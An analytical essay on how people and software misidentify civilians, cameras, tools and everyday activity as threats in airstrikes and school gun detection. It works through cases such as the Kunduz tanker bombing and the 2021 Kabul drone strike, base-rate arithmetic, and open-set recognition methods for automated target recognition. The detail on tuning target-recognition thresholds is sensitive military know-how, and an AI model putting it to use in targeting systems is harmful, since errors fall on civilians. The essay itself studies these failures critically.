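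In Ramadi, Iraq, on 12 November 2015, observers mistook a child for an object. They saw someone dragging "an unknown heavy object", which was the child, and the strike killed the child. Reviewers noticed the second, smaller person when they replayed the footage on a 62-inch high-definition television, so the detail was in the video but the live observers had missed it. Software has an advantage here because it processes every pixel it receives, regardless of screen size. Airwars adds that in other cases, people looked at better images only after an allegation of civilian harm, and those images showed that the supposed weapons had never been there. Where nobody alleged harm, such mistakes may still count as successful strikes.

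Cameras are especially dangerous to carry because journalists hold them up to the eye, rest them on the shoulder and point them at soldiers. On 12 July 2007, two American Apache helicopters attacked a group of men in eastern Baghdad. The dead included the Reuters photographer Namir Noor-Eldeen, aged 22, and his driver, Saeed Chmagh. On the cockpit video, which WikiLeaks published in 2010, a crew member reports a rocket-propelled grenade launcher as Noor-Eldeen crouches at the corner of a building with a long lens. The US Army's investigation concluded that the cameras could easily be mistaken for slung Kalashnikovs.

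The investigation also reported that soldiers found rifles and a grenade launcher among the dead, and some of the men in the video seem to be armed. A perfect detector might therefore have identified two cameras and several real weapons, and the crews might still have attacked. The presence of armed men would not have made the journalists lawful targets, but it would have changed the question from who was holding a weapon to how much harm to nearby civilians the attack would justify.

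A grenade launcher is much longer than a camera, but an object looks shorter when it points towards the viewer. Its apparent length is its true length multiplied by the sine of the angle between the object and the line of sight. A 95-centimetre launcher pointing within 20 degrees of the line of sight therefore looks at most about 32 centimetres long, similar to a camera with a large lens. Length is least useful for telling the two apart when the object points at the person who has to decide which it is, which is also when a real launcher would be most dangerous.

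An Israeli tank crew killed another Reuters cameraman, Fadel Shana, in Gaza on 16 April 2008 after he had set up a television camera on a tripod. Israel's military advocate general later wrote to Reuters that the crew could not determine whether the object was an anti-tank missile, a mortar or a television camera, but considered the decision to fire sound. This seems like the kind of doubt in which article 50(1) protects a person. A classifier with those three classes might have split its score evenly among them, but one with only the first two could only have labelled the camera as a weapon.

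### Why a hurried viewer sees a gun

Psychologists have used laboratory experiments to study how expectations affect what people see in someone's hand. In *Prejudice and Perception* (2001), Keith Payne showed American students a Black or a white face and then a picture of a handgun or a hand tool, each for a fifth of a second. The students had to ignore the face and press a key for "gun" or "tool". When they could take their time, they made few mistakes, but they identified guns faster after a Black face. When Payne gave them half a second to answer, they made many more mistakes, and called tools guns more often after a Black face than after a white one.

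Payne then separated two influences on the answers. Let C be the chance that the viewer's answer follows the picture, and A the chance of saying "gun" when it does not. After a Black face, then,

chance of calling a gun a gun = C + A × (1 − C)

chance of calling a tool a gun = A × (1 − C)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives C, and A follows. Payne found that the deadline lowered C but left A about the same. Suppose A is 60 per cent. If C is 90 per cent, the viewer mistakes 6 per cent of tools for guns. If haste lowers C to 40 per cent, the figure rises to 36 per cent, although the viewer is no more biased than before. A blurred image would presumably have much the same effect as haste.

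Andrew Todd, Kelsey Thiem and Rebecca Neel repeated the task in 2016 with faces of adults and of five-year-old boys. White participants again found it harder to recognise harmless objects after seeing Black faces, and the effect was just as strong with children's faces. Other researchers ask people to decide whether to shoot armed or unarmed figures in a video game. In *The Turban Effect* (2008), Christian Unkelbach, Joseph Forgas and Thomas Denson found that participants in Australia were more likely to shoot figures in Muslim headgear. Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin pooled 42 such studies in 2015 and found that people shot armed Black targets faster than armed white ones and took longer to decide not to shoot unarmed Black targets. The average effects were small.

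Most participants in these experiments were civilians who pressed buttons, so their error rates don't carry over to soldiers. But expectation had a similar influence in one of CNA's cases from the invasion of Iraq. On 28 March 2003, two American A-10 pilots near Basra saw something orange on a convoy and wondered whether it was a panel that marks friendly vehicles. Their controller told them that no friendly forces were near, so they rejected that explanation, decided that the orange objects were rockets, the type of target they expected, and attacked. The objects were large, bright panels on a British convoy, and the attack killed one soldier and wounded four.

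A classifier's training data can play a role similar to A, even though the classifier has no deadline in Payne's sense. If nine in ten of the long, thin objects people are holding in the training pictures are rifles, a network that cannot distinguish rifles from other such objects will learn to label them all "rifle", because that label is usually correct in training. Combat footage is likely to have this imbalance, whereas the proportions may be reversed in a village at harvest time.

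Training a detector on look-alikes can reduce false alarms when the image is sharp enough. Francisco Pérez-Hernández, Siham Tabik and colleagues (2020) collected pictures of pistols and knives, and of smartphones, banknotes, purses and cards, which people hold in similar ways. They trained separate networks to tell pairs of these objects apart, and got fewer false alarms than with a single detector for all of them. An army could do the same with rifles, spades, sickles and tripods if someone collected the pictures.

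### Gun detectors in American schools

Some American schools run software that searches their security camera video for guns. These systems provide the best public record of how machines misidentify objects in people's hands, because pupils, parents and inspectors can complain about the errors.

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was sitting with friends and eating crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice when Omnilert software flagged a possible gun. According to a lawsuit that Allen and three other students filed in November 2026, police officers arrived with guns drawn, made the teenagers kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. The lawsuit also claims that the software put the probability of a gun at 90 per cent, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026).

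Maryland's inspector general for education found that the crisp packet, which most news reports blamed, was only part of the cause. The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, reports that the software reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near the hip or pocket and held something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. Matthews adds that the object's reflective surface contributed. The software had apparently learned what a hand looks like when it holds a gun. That cue is useful when the object is small and blurred, but it also means the software can flag people for how they hold a harmless object.

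People then reviewed the alert, as the system requires. Omnilert's staff forwarded it at 7:04 p.m., and within two minutes the school system's safety staff had looked at the images and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, who had not seen the cancellation, reported the alert to a police officer assigned to the school. The first police arrived at 7:23, about 17 minutes after the cancellation. The inspector general found that a user who enlarged the picture on a phone could easily overlook the cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The wrong label therefore led to harm even though staff had already corrected it. An army that sends target labels to many units would have to get a correction to all of them before any of them fires.

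Allen's family suspected racial bias. The inspector general found none, reasoning that the software analyzes a moving object, not a person's race or gender. But software that receives no information about race can still make more errors with dark-skinned people, for example if its training pictures show few of them. Comparing error rates between skin tones would show whether this software does. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software could answer.

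Less than three weeks later, students were relocated because of another Omnilert alert at Parkville High School in the same county, and no gun was found there either, according to the AI Incident Database's *Baltimore County Public Schools community*.

A competing system, ZeroEyes, mistook a clarinet for a gun and caused a "Code Red" lockdown at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, on 9 December 2025. News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) cites a police report that the boy wore camouflage and held the instrument "in the position of a shouldered rifle". Human reviewers had confirmed the threat before anyone called the police, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2025). The reviewers saw the same posture and clothing as the software, so their check was not independent of its mistake. A farmer in an old army jacket with a hoe on his shoulder would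 give the software and the reviewers the same cues.

Weapons detectors that don't rely on images can also misidentify civilian objects. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania was one of several schools that agreed to help train Wi-AI, which looks for weapons in Wi-Fi signals. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the school switched the system off in November 2026 because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns.

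The inspector general's report also contains rare figures on how often false alarms occur. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects that its software initially flagged. Of the alerts that went on to the Baltimore County schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police, so fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's initial detections led to a justified call. According to the lawsuit, the 1 per cent figure means that more than 99 per cent of alerts were false. Matthews points out that this doesn't follow, because some alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

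Neither figure measures how often the software is wrong about a given person or camera. The Banner mentions thousands of alerts and 9,500 cameras. If 5,000 alerts reached the schools in those two years, the software must have flagged about 125,000 objects. That is about 170 a day, or one per camera every eight weeks. Because real guns are so rare in schools, almost all of a detector's alarms can be false even if it rarely flags anything at any one camera.

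Making the software less sensitive would reduce these alarms but miss more guns. A student who survived a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, in January 2025 has sued Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to detect the attacker's handgun. The student also alleges, in a case no court has yet decided, that the company did not disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit detection. These conditions are usually worse for a drone over a battlefield than for a camera in a corridor.

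The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) concludes that no system it covers is completely accurate and that a person must verify every alert. In a school, someone can usually do that by walking over and looking, but a soldier watching a ridge through a camera cannot, and an autonomous weapon has no person to verify what it detects.

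### Real rifles that belong to civilians

Owning a gun is common in many countries at war. Aaron Karp of the Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, estimated that in 2017 civilians held about 53 firearms, legal and illegal, for every 100 residents in Yemen, 32 in Lebanon, 20 in Iraq, 12 or 13 in Afghanistan and 10 in Ukraine. The estimates are rough because few of these countries have complete registers. They include pistols, and some people own several guns, so they do not show what share of people would have a rifle with them at a given moment. The Ukrainian figure also predates the 2022 invasion, when the government handed out thousands of rifles to volunteers.

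People carry these weapons to hunt, to guard animals or shops, to protect themselves from robbers, or because it is customary. None of this is direct participation in hostilities. Firing a gun can also be innocent, since guests at Afghan weddings sometimes fire into the air to celebrate. On 1 July 2002, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a group at Deh Rawud in central Afghanistan after aircraft had observed fire from the ground. CNA records that the group turned out to be a wedding party. Software that correctly detected the rifles and muzzle flashes would have strengthened the case for attack.

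Military rules have often accounted for civilians having weapons. Under the Standing Rules of Engagement that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005, soldiers may use force in self-defence against a hostile act or hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force. Possessing a weapon does not establish hostile intent by itself, although it can contribute to that judgement. From 2003, the American occupation authority in Iraq allowed people to keep rifles at home but restricted who could carry them in public.

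The rules for the American-led force in Somalia in 1992 and 1993 distinguished between types of weapon. According to F. M. Lorenz, the force's senior lawyer, soldiers could treat machine guns that need a crew, which Somali militias often mounted on pickups, as a threat whether or not the crew showed hostile intent. They could use deadly force against someone with a personal weapon only if that person committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Recognition software could support this rule, because a heavy machine gun is easier to see than a rifle and is better evidence of a fighter, since civilians such as shepherds rarely own one.

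Such rules protect armed civilians only if soldiers judge intent correctly. In Kunar the commander approved the attack because someone seemed to have a weapon and because the digging, the location and the earlier attacks seemed to show the hostile intent that the rules required. The supposed weapon made these other cues look more threatening, and the cues made it easier to believe there was a weapon.

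### 123 alarms in a town of 2,000 adults

How much a detected rifle reveals about its carrier depends on the base rate, which is the share of fighters in the population observed. In an invented example, a drone watches a town of 2,000 adults, 20 of whom are armed fighters. Of the 1,980 civilians, 99 (5 per cent) carry rifles and another 99 carry long tools such as spades. The detector flags 95 per cent of rifles, whoever holds them, and 10 per cent of tools. The example assumes, for simplicity, that it flags no one else.

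| Group | People | Alarms from this detector | Alarms from a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed fighters | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Civilians with rifles | 99 | 94 | 99 |
| Civilians with long tools | 99 | 10 | 0 |
| Other civilians | 1,782 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 123 | 119 |
| Fighters as a share of alarms | | 15% | 17% |

The detector flags about 123 people, of whom only 19 are fighters. A detector that recognised rifles perfectly would also flag the one fighter the first detector missed, and it would stop flagging the ten civilians with tools. But it would flag every civilian with a rifle, five more than before. The number of civilians flagged would therefore fall only from about 104 to 99, and the share of fighters among the people flagged would rise only from 15 to 17 per cent.

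If no civilian in the town owned a rifle, the same detector would raise 29 alarms, 19 of them (about 66 per cent) for fighters. A perfect detector would increase that share to 100 per cent. Better recognition therefore helps a great deal where only fighters carry guns, but very little where guns are common. If an army tests its detector on a training ground where every rifle belongs to a soldier, the results will reflect places where only fighters are armed, but the army may end up fighting where many civilians have guns too.

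A high detection threshold would not separate fighters from armed civilians, because the civilians' rifles are real and the software can correctly detect them with high confidence. An observer needs other evidence to pick out the fighters. There are about five armed civilians for each fighter, so for a person with a rifle to be a fighter with 90 per cent probability, that evidence must be about 45 times as common among fighters as among armed civilians.

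A uniform can help observers distinguish fighters from armed civilians. Suppose an area has 20 fighters and 100 civilians, all carrying rifles. If 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of the civilians wear a uniform, 18 fighters and one civilian have both a rifle and a uniform, so about 95 per cent of the people who fit that description are fighters. However, irregular fighters often wear no uniform, and observers then tend to rely on behaviour. Suppose that 80 per cent of the fighters walk in groups, but so do 20 per cent of the armed civilians, perhaps because they hunt together. That description fits 16 fighters and 20 civilians, so an attacker who relied on it would be wrong more often than right.

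## Crowds, digging and driving read as hostile activity

Civilians in a war zone dig beside roads, gather around trucks, load cars and drive fast, any of which can look like preparation for an attack. As far as the published accounts show, people rather than software interpreted the activity in every strike described here. The evidence on how software interprets such activity comes from laboratory tests, mostly on YouTube and film clips.

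### From tracks to patterns

A tracker follows a person or vehicle through a video by predicting its position in the next frame and looking for a detection nearby. The resulting track is a list of positions and times, which also shows stops and the distance to other tracks. Activity recognition compares tracks with patterns that engineers write by hand or a neural network learns from labelled examples. A handwritten pattern for planting a bomb might be that two to five people stop by a road after dark, stay within a few metres of one spot for at least ten minutes and then leave.

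A farmer and two sons clearing an irrigation ditch could match that pattern. Ditches often run beside roads, and where farmers take turns using the water, some turns can fall at night. If the tracks are the same, the software receives the same numbers for both activities, so more training can't help it tell them apart. If 95 of every 100 such tracks come from farmers, even the best possible track classifier can only flag all 100 or none.

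Sharper video would show posture and tools, but civilians and people burying bombs both use spades. The useful evidence is mostly not visible on video, such as who owns the field and whose turn it is to use the water. *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, found that errors in judging hostile intent were a major cause of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that the problem was worse where troops did not know the local society. Some soldiers who deployed before 2011 said their cultural training should have dealt more with common behaviour and less with social norms.

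The clinic also criticises the American rule itself, which requires the threat to be imminent but defines this only as "not necessarily" immediate or instantaneous. To train a network to recognise hostile intent, engineers would need people to label example videos, and those people would have to apply the same vague rule.

NATO called in an air strike in Kandahar province on people it assumed were planting a bomb, then acknowledged that they were civilians. The strike killed five and wounded two, according to *NATO Confirms Kandahar Air Strike Killed Five Civilians*, and officials could not say what the group had been doing. After a strike in Nawa district, Helmand, the NATO-led force ISAF first said that it had killed three insurgents and had no reports of civilian casualties. The Nation's *More Civilians Slaughtered in Afghanistan in US Airstrike* quotes ISAF's later admission that it might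 have killed civilians by accident.

A third case remains disputed. The Jerusalem Post's *Afghan police claim US airstrike killed five farmers* reports that a district police chief said the dead had been loading cucumbers into a taxi at 11:30 p.m. to take to the city of Kandahar. An American spokeswoman said they were militants putting explosives in a van. The accounts agree that five men were loading a vehicle at night, and a system based on movement could have detected no more than that.

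Gunfire is also ambiguous. Before the attack on the wedding party at Deh Rawud in 2002, aircrews had seen fire from the ground. Software can detect muzzle flashes, but from directly overhead, celebratory shots and shots at the aircraft both travel towards the camera. If the gunner is using tracer rounds, software could check whether the fire follows the aircraft as it moves. Otherwise, telling the two apart may require someone from the district who knows there is a wedding that night.

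### Kunduz, 4 September 2009

On 3 September 2009, insurgents in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers and killed one of the drivers. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the tankers got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from a German base. The insurgents enlisted people from nearby villages to siphon off fuel so that the tankers could move again.

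An aircraft found the tankers at about 00:15. It sent live video to the German command centre showing the two tankers, several other vehicles and many people. An informant told the Germans that armed insurgents were emptying the tankers and that no civilians were there. The commander, whom the Court calls Colonel K., had someone call the informant at least seven times to check, and was again told that only insurgents were present.

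At 00:48 the aircraft left because it was low on fuel. ISAF headquarters would send a replacement only if troops were in contact with the enemy, so the colonel declared that they were, although there had been no contact. Two American F-15s arrived at about 01:10. The pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the people, but the colonel refused and ordered them to bomb. They dropped two 500-pound bombs at 01:49. Two sons of Abdul Hanan, aged 12 and 8, were among the dead.

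The video matched the informant's account, and the German federal prosecutor later counted this in the colonel's favour. But it matched only on visible facts, such as the tankers and the siphoning. The prosecutor also noted that the Taliban dressed like civilians, so the video could not confirm the claim that no villagers were there.

The time of night was just as ambiguous. The nearest village was at least 850 metres away. The prosecutor thought that an objective observer would not have expected civilians there at that hour. It was Ramadan, when Muslims fast by day, and Hanan argued that many civilians were outdoors for that reason, but a German appeal court found that he had offered no suitable evidence for this. A system that had learned what is normal at 2 a.m. from other months would probably also have rated the presence of civilians as unlikely.

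Nobody has established how many people died. The fireball burned many bodies beyond recognition, and the bodies were gone by the time German investigators reached the river.

| Source | Dead | Civilians among them |
|---|---|---|
| German federal prosecutor | Probably about 50 dead or injured | Significantly fewer than the Taliban |
| Afghan presidential commission | 99 | 30 |
| UN mission in Afghanistan | 109 on its list of possible victims | 74 |
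| Range of reports before the German parliament's inquiry | 14 to 142 | 14 to 113 |

Germany paid 5,000 dollars each to the families of 91 dead and to 11 injured people.

The prosecutor closed the criminal case in April 2010 because the colonel had not expected to harm civilians. The prosecutor accepted that the villagers had not been taking a direct part in hostilities, including those helping the Taliban to free the tankers. Software that correctly recognised "helping to free a hijacked tanker" would therefore still not have identified a lawful human target. The UN mission thought it should have been clear that many civilians were near the tankers. The parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2011 that the colonel had broken some of ISAF's rules of engagement and should not have ordered the strike, but found his decision understandable.

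Hanan's complaint in Strasbourg was about the quality of the German investigation, so the Court did not rule on whether the bombing was lawful. On 16 February 2021 it held unanimously that Germany had not violated the right to life, according to the press release in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021). ECCHR, a human rights organisation in Berlin, was disappointed by the outcome, but its *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility* (2021) stresses that the Court confirmed Germany's duty to investigate.

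Tracking software might have shown people walking between the sandbank and the village, if the cameras covered enough ground. The 850-metre walk takes about ten minutes, and the F-15s were overhead for almost 40 minutes before the bombs fell. Seeing people make that walk would have been a reason to ask the informant harder questions, but not proof that they were civilians, since insurgents can live in villages too. The low pass that the pilots suggested could not have identified anyone, but it would have given the villagers a chance to leave. The prosecutor objected that a warning could also have let the Taliban fighters escape.

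### Kabul, 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, a bombing at Kabul airport during the American evacuation killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. U.S. Central Command (2021) says its forces then received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in 36 hours. A white Toyota Corolla was a recurring detail. On the morning of 29 August, as many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that analysts linked to the Islamic State's Afghan branch, ISIS-K, when a white Corolla arrived. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American charity, Nutrition and Education International.

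| Time | What the observers saw |
|---|---|
| 8:52 | The Corolla reaches the compound, where a man hands over a bag |
| 9:05 | It picks up another man carrying a bag |
| 9:35 | It stops at a second compound, which contained the charity's office |
| 11:19 | Three men unload bags and jugs there |
| 12:11 to 1:27 | It stops outside an office building |
| 2:00 to 3:47 | Back at the charity, men load items that analysts take for explosives |
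| 4:11 to 4:39 | It drops off its passengers one by one |
| 4:51 | It backs into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and a man approaches |
| 4:53 | A Hellfire missile hits it |

Just Security, an American law site, reports that the bag was a laptop bag from Ahmadi's boss and that it matched intelligence on how ISIS-K had carried out the airport attack. The containers held water. Just Security says Ahmadi was taking it home, where the supply was erratic, while Airwars says he collected it for aid distribution. An official told the military investigation that the driver had loaded the car "carefully" and "gingerly", which counted as another reason for suspicion, although people also handle water carefully because it is heavy and spills.

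With so many reports, some were likely to match what an innocent driver did that day. Suppose each of 60 reports had an independent 2 per cent chance of matching something an ordinary driver did. The chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.98^60, or about 70 per cent, and the chance of two or more would be about 34 per cent. A chance match looks like confirmation to someone already following one car. At about the time the men unloaded the jugs, for example, American forces learned from intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies.

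The strike killed three men and seven children. The crew fired while the car was stationary because they thought this would reduce the risk to civilians, but the car was in the courtyard of Ahmadi's home. The military's inquiry noted that trees and an overhang had limited the view. The team reported only two men at the site. A later review of the video found a few partly hidden figures moving in the courtyard. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that there was evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch.

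A large fireball then seemed to confirm that the car had carried explosives. Central Command later judged that a propane tank behind the car most likely caused the fireball.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people under oath. The full report is classified, but the summary in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) found no violation of law. It blamed "execution errors" combined with breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. He recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better sharing of information during an operation and a review of how crews check for civilians before a strike.

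General Kenneth McKenzie, who led Central Command, said the strike had not been rushed, since the team had watched the car for eight hours. He also said there had been no time to develop a "pattern of life", meaning a picture of what the people under observation normally do. Both statements can be true, because eight hours of observation showed only what Ahmadi did that day. Watching him for a week might have shown that hauling water was part of his routine.

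Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser who called the Barisha strike a misidentification, has analysed thousands of American strikes. He told Schifrin and Rogin that the Kabul pattern had occurred repeatedly. One of his examples is a 2010 strike, evidently the one in Uruzgan. Special forces knew the direction of an enemy force, searched that way with a drone and followed the nearest vehicles they found.

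### Speed, gates and white bags

On 11 May 2017 the US-led coalition against Islamic State struck a vehicle because of its speed. Airwars found this reason in a declassified document that the military released more than three years later. The strike killed two civilians, and officials who reviewed the video soon identified them as children. A tracker can measure speed more accurately than a person can, but the inference from speed to hostility was weak because anyone who fears an air attack has a good reason to drive fast.

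Reactions to a warning are also hard to interpret. In 2016 the coalition fired warning rockets over civilian fuel trucks in Syria. Some drivers swerved sharply, while others got out, waited a while and went back to their trucks, presumably because they thought the danger had passed. A rule that treated swerving as evasion, or returning to the truck as defiance, would have wrongly classified these frightened civilians as targets.

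*“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) examines the American military's own assessments of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. On 21 September 2015, a strike on two homes in Mosul killed four civilians and injured two. The planners had believed that one of the homes was an Islamic State coordination centre, partly because up to seven men stood outside and some of them opened and closed a gate for arriving vehicles. The assessment called this a sign of "some access control". Nobody had seen a weapon, which the planners did not find unusual because Islamic State fighters tended to hide theirs. The reviewers thought that more video might have revealed women and domestic activity. They could not replay the original footage because an equipment error had left no recording.

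In November 2016 a task force looking for an explosives factory north of Raqqa saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that bomb-makers use. It struck a truck leaving the compound, then struck three buildings as well because it saw what looked like secondary explosions. A later assessment found no ammonium nitrate and no secondary explosions. The truck had been next to a building that reflected the blast, and observers, as in Kabul, had treated the effects of their own missile as evidence about the target. The compound was probably a cotton gin, and the military acknowledged two civilian deaths.

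### Tests on unfamiliar activities

Activity-recognition networks usually learn from short clips, each labelled with one action. Newer "open-vocabulary" models let the user type in the list of actions, as Perception Encoder does with objects. *Video-STAR* (2025) presents one such model, and versions of it scored between about 82 and 95 per cent when tested on collections of clips other than the one they had trained on. In another common test, "base-to-novel", models train on the frequent actions in a collection and are tested on the less frequent ones.

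Actions that are rare in these collections may still be ordinary. UCF-101, a standard collection, has 13,320 short clips of 101 everyday activities, including many sports. *Robust Zero-Shot Generalization for Open-Vocabulary Action Recognition via Task Arithmetic* (2026) uses UCF-101, a large set of YouTube clips, a set drawn mostly from films, and XD-Violence, a collection of violent events with sound. Most of these clips show people fairly close up, and somebody selected each one because it contains a recognisable action. Drone video can run for hours, with small figures seen from above and no useful sound. High scores on these collections are therefore weak evidence of how a model would interpret Ahmadi's day.

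Training data are growing quickly. *Action100M* (2026) describes most earlier collections as limited to narrow fields such as cooking or toy assembly, with fewer than a million examples. It offers about 100 million, taken from online instructional videos and labelled by AI models. A model trained on it might become very good at recognising someone digging a ditch, but a correct label would not show whether the person was about to bury something.

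Armies may also want to train a system to recognise a rare activity from only a few examples. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) sets up a test for this, in which the system must also recognise when a clip shows none of the activities it has learned.

Software that searches video for events described in words has a weakness resembling confirmation bias. It returns the moment in a long video that best fits the description, and *Not All Inputs Are Valid* (2026) found that earlier methods did this even when the description had nothing to do with the video. A model that could reject such requests beat the best older method by about 16 per cent on one measure. Rejection works best when the request is very different from anything in the video. An analyst who searched the Kabul footage for "men loading explosives into a car" would probably still have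 got the men loading the Corolla, because only one word of the request was wrong.

### What software would change

An automated system could easily have started with the same suspicion as the people in Kabul. McKenzie said they chose the Corolla because of its movement at a known location of interest, and a program that scored cars by their visits to suspect addresses would have chosen it too.

Software could also repeat the mistake of counting related cues as separate evidence. Suppose the odds that a given car carries a bomb are 1 to 1,000, and an observer notes six cues, such as bags, jugs and careful loading, each three times as likely with a bomber as with anyone else. If the cues are independent, the observer can multiply the odds by 3 six times, or by 729, which gives a probability of about 42 per cent. But if all six cues follow from the fact that the driver delivers supplies for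 a living, they should count roughly as one, and the probability is only about 0.3 per cent. A simple program that treated the cues as independent would make this mistake every time. A network could learn that the cues tend to occur together, but only if its training data included enough innocent delivery drivers.

Those data could also carry over human errors. If an army labels its training videos according to what its analysts believed at the time, a video of men opening a gate in Mosul may stay labeled "access control" unless someone corrects it after the inquiry.

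Software would examine the eighth hour of video as thoroughly as the first. In Kabul, it would also have searched every frame for children, though the crew might have had only two minutes after the first detection to receive the warning and act on it. In Mosul, the planners gave no weight to the absence of weapons, but software could have weighed it properly. If, say, 80 per cent of groups of fighters show no weapons, compared with 99 per cent of groups of civilians, seeing none should lower the odds that a group is made up of fighters by about a fifth.

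Expectation is harder to remove. A model that classified each stop without access to the intelligence reports would have had no basis for connecting a water jug with a bomb. But armies combine video with intelligence because either is often useless without the other, and the reports would influence a system that received both, as they influenced the analysts. A compromise would be to have a second model, or a person who had not read the reports, assess the video alone, and to show the crew where the two assessments differ.

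Automation would also add errors. A tracker can lose a car behind a building and pick up a similar one on the other side. If it has a 99 per cent chance of picking up the right car each time, and the car is hidden 50 times in a day, it has only about a 61 per cent chance of still following the original car at the end. White Corollas are common in Kabul, and a switch would attach one driver's history to another.

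The larger change would be that more people come under suspicion. McKenzie said his forces had tracked many others that day, but none as closely as Ahmadi, because their resources were limited. Software that followed every car in a city would remove that limit. If it tracked 100,000 innocent drivers, and one in a thousand had a day that fitted the intelligence as well as Ahmadi's did, it would report 100 of them.

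## Rejecting unfamiliar objects and describing whole scenes

Engineers have worked for years on some of these weaknesses. They can let the software label an object "unknown", train it on more varied pictures, or use a model that describes the whole scene in words. No published test covers these wartime scenes, so the evidence comes from laboratory tests on everyday photographs, satellite pictures and radar images of ships and civilian vehicles, and from official accounts of a few strikes.

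### Letting the software answer "unknown"

Open-set recognition allows a classifier to label an object "unknown". The simplest version adds a confidence threshold to an ordinary classifier. As Zhao, Fang and colleagues explain in *Known Meets Unknown* (2025), engineers run the classifier on examples of the known classes and set the threshold at the lowest confidence it gives any of them. Any later object that scores below the threshold is labelled unknown. The combine harvester that scored 83 per cent for "tank" would be labelled unknown only if every known example had scored higher. A single blurred tank at 60 per cent would lower the threshold to 60, and the harvester would still be classified as a tank.

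The confidence comes from softmax, which only compares the classes with one another. Other methods recover some of the information that softmax discards.

In 2016, Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult introduced OpenMax, which lets classification software label an object "unknown". During set-up, the software averages the raw scores of the correctly classified training examples in each class, such as tanks or trucks. It then measures how far each example lies from its class's average and fits a statistical curve, a Weibull distribution, to the largest distances. For a new object, the software measures the distance from each class's average and uses the curve to convert it into a probability that the object is too unusual to belong to that class. It moves that share of the class's score to an extra "unknown" class, then applies softmax to turn the scores into probabilities.

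The harvester has scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0 for tank, armoured carrier, truck and car. These scores might be so unlike a typical tank's that the curve gives a 75 per cent probability that the object is not a tank. A simplified version of the method that corrects only the top class would then move 3 of the 4 points from "tank" to "unknown". Softmax would give "unknown" 59 per cent, "armoured carrier" 22 per cent and "tank" 8 per cent. If the harvester's scores were close to a typical tank's, almost no points would move to "unknown" and the label would remain "tank".

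The energy score is simpler. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, give the standard formula, which without its optional scaling factor is

energy = −log(sum of e^(score) over all classes)

Known objects should have low energy and unknown ones high energy. The two networks that gave the harvester identical softmax results now give different answers:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
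| Raw scores | 4, 2, 1, 0 | −6, −8, −9, −10 |
| Softmax result for "tank" | 83% | 83% |
| Sum of the powers of e | 65.7 | 0.003 |
| Energy | −4.2 | 5.8 |

If engineers set the limit at −3 because nearly all real targets fall below it, the software rejects the harvester when using the second network but accepts it when using the first. The energy score therefore helps only if the network gives low raw scores to unfamiliar objects, which ordinary training does not directly reward.

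Safaei and colleagues (2022), two of whom worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, warned in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* that existing algorithms were not robust to classes missing from their training data. *Extended Openmax approach for the classification of radar images* adapts OpenMax, a method for rejecting unknown classes, to the ten vehicle types in the MSTAR radar dataset. Neither paper shows that any weapon in use can reject unfamiliar objects.

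### What the usual measure counts

To compare methods, researchers usually set the threshold so that the software accepts 95 per cent of known objects, and then measure the share of unknown objects that it accepts. They call this share FPR95, for "false positive rate at 95 per cent". At an FPR95 of 30 per cent, the software gives 30 of every 100 unknown objects a label from the list. If the list has only military types, all 30 get a target label. The software also rejects 5 of every 100 real targets.

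The same abbreviation has a second meaning. As Gursoy and Mansard explain, the widely used test program OpenOOD sets the threshold so that the software catches 95 per cent of the *unknown* objects, then measures the share of known objects that the software wrongly flags as unknown. A score of 30 per cent then means that only 5 of 100 unknown objects get a label, while the attacker loses 30 of 100 real targets. Civilians would be much safer with this second setting, so readers need to check which meaning a figure uses.

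Another measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown object is scored as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen known one. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and perfect separation gives 100.

### Similar unknowns are much harder

Many recent methods use vision-language models, which take images and text together. Small models of this kind, like Perception Encoder, can score how well a picture matches a name. The MCM method (2022) compares the picture only with the names of the known classes. NegLabel (2024) adds 10,000 other names and calculates the known names' share of the total match score. If "combine harvester" is among the added names, it can draw most of the match away from "tank". AdaNeg (2024) and a method from *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) also learn from the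 unlabelled pictures that arrive during use.

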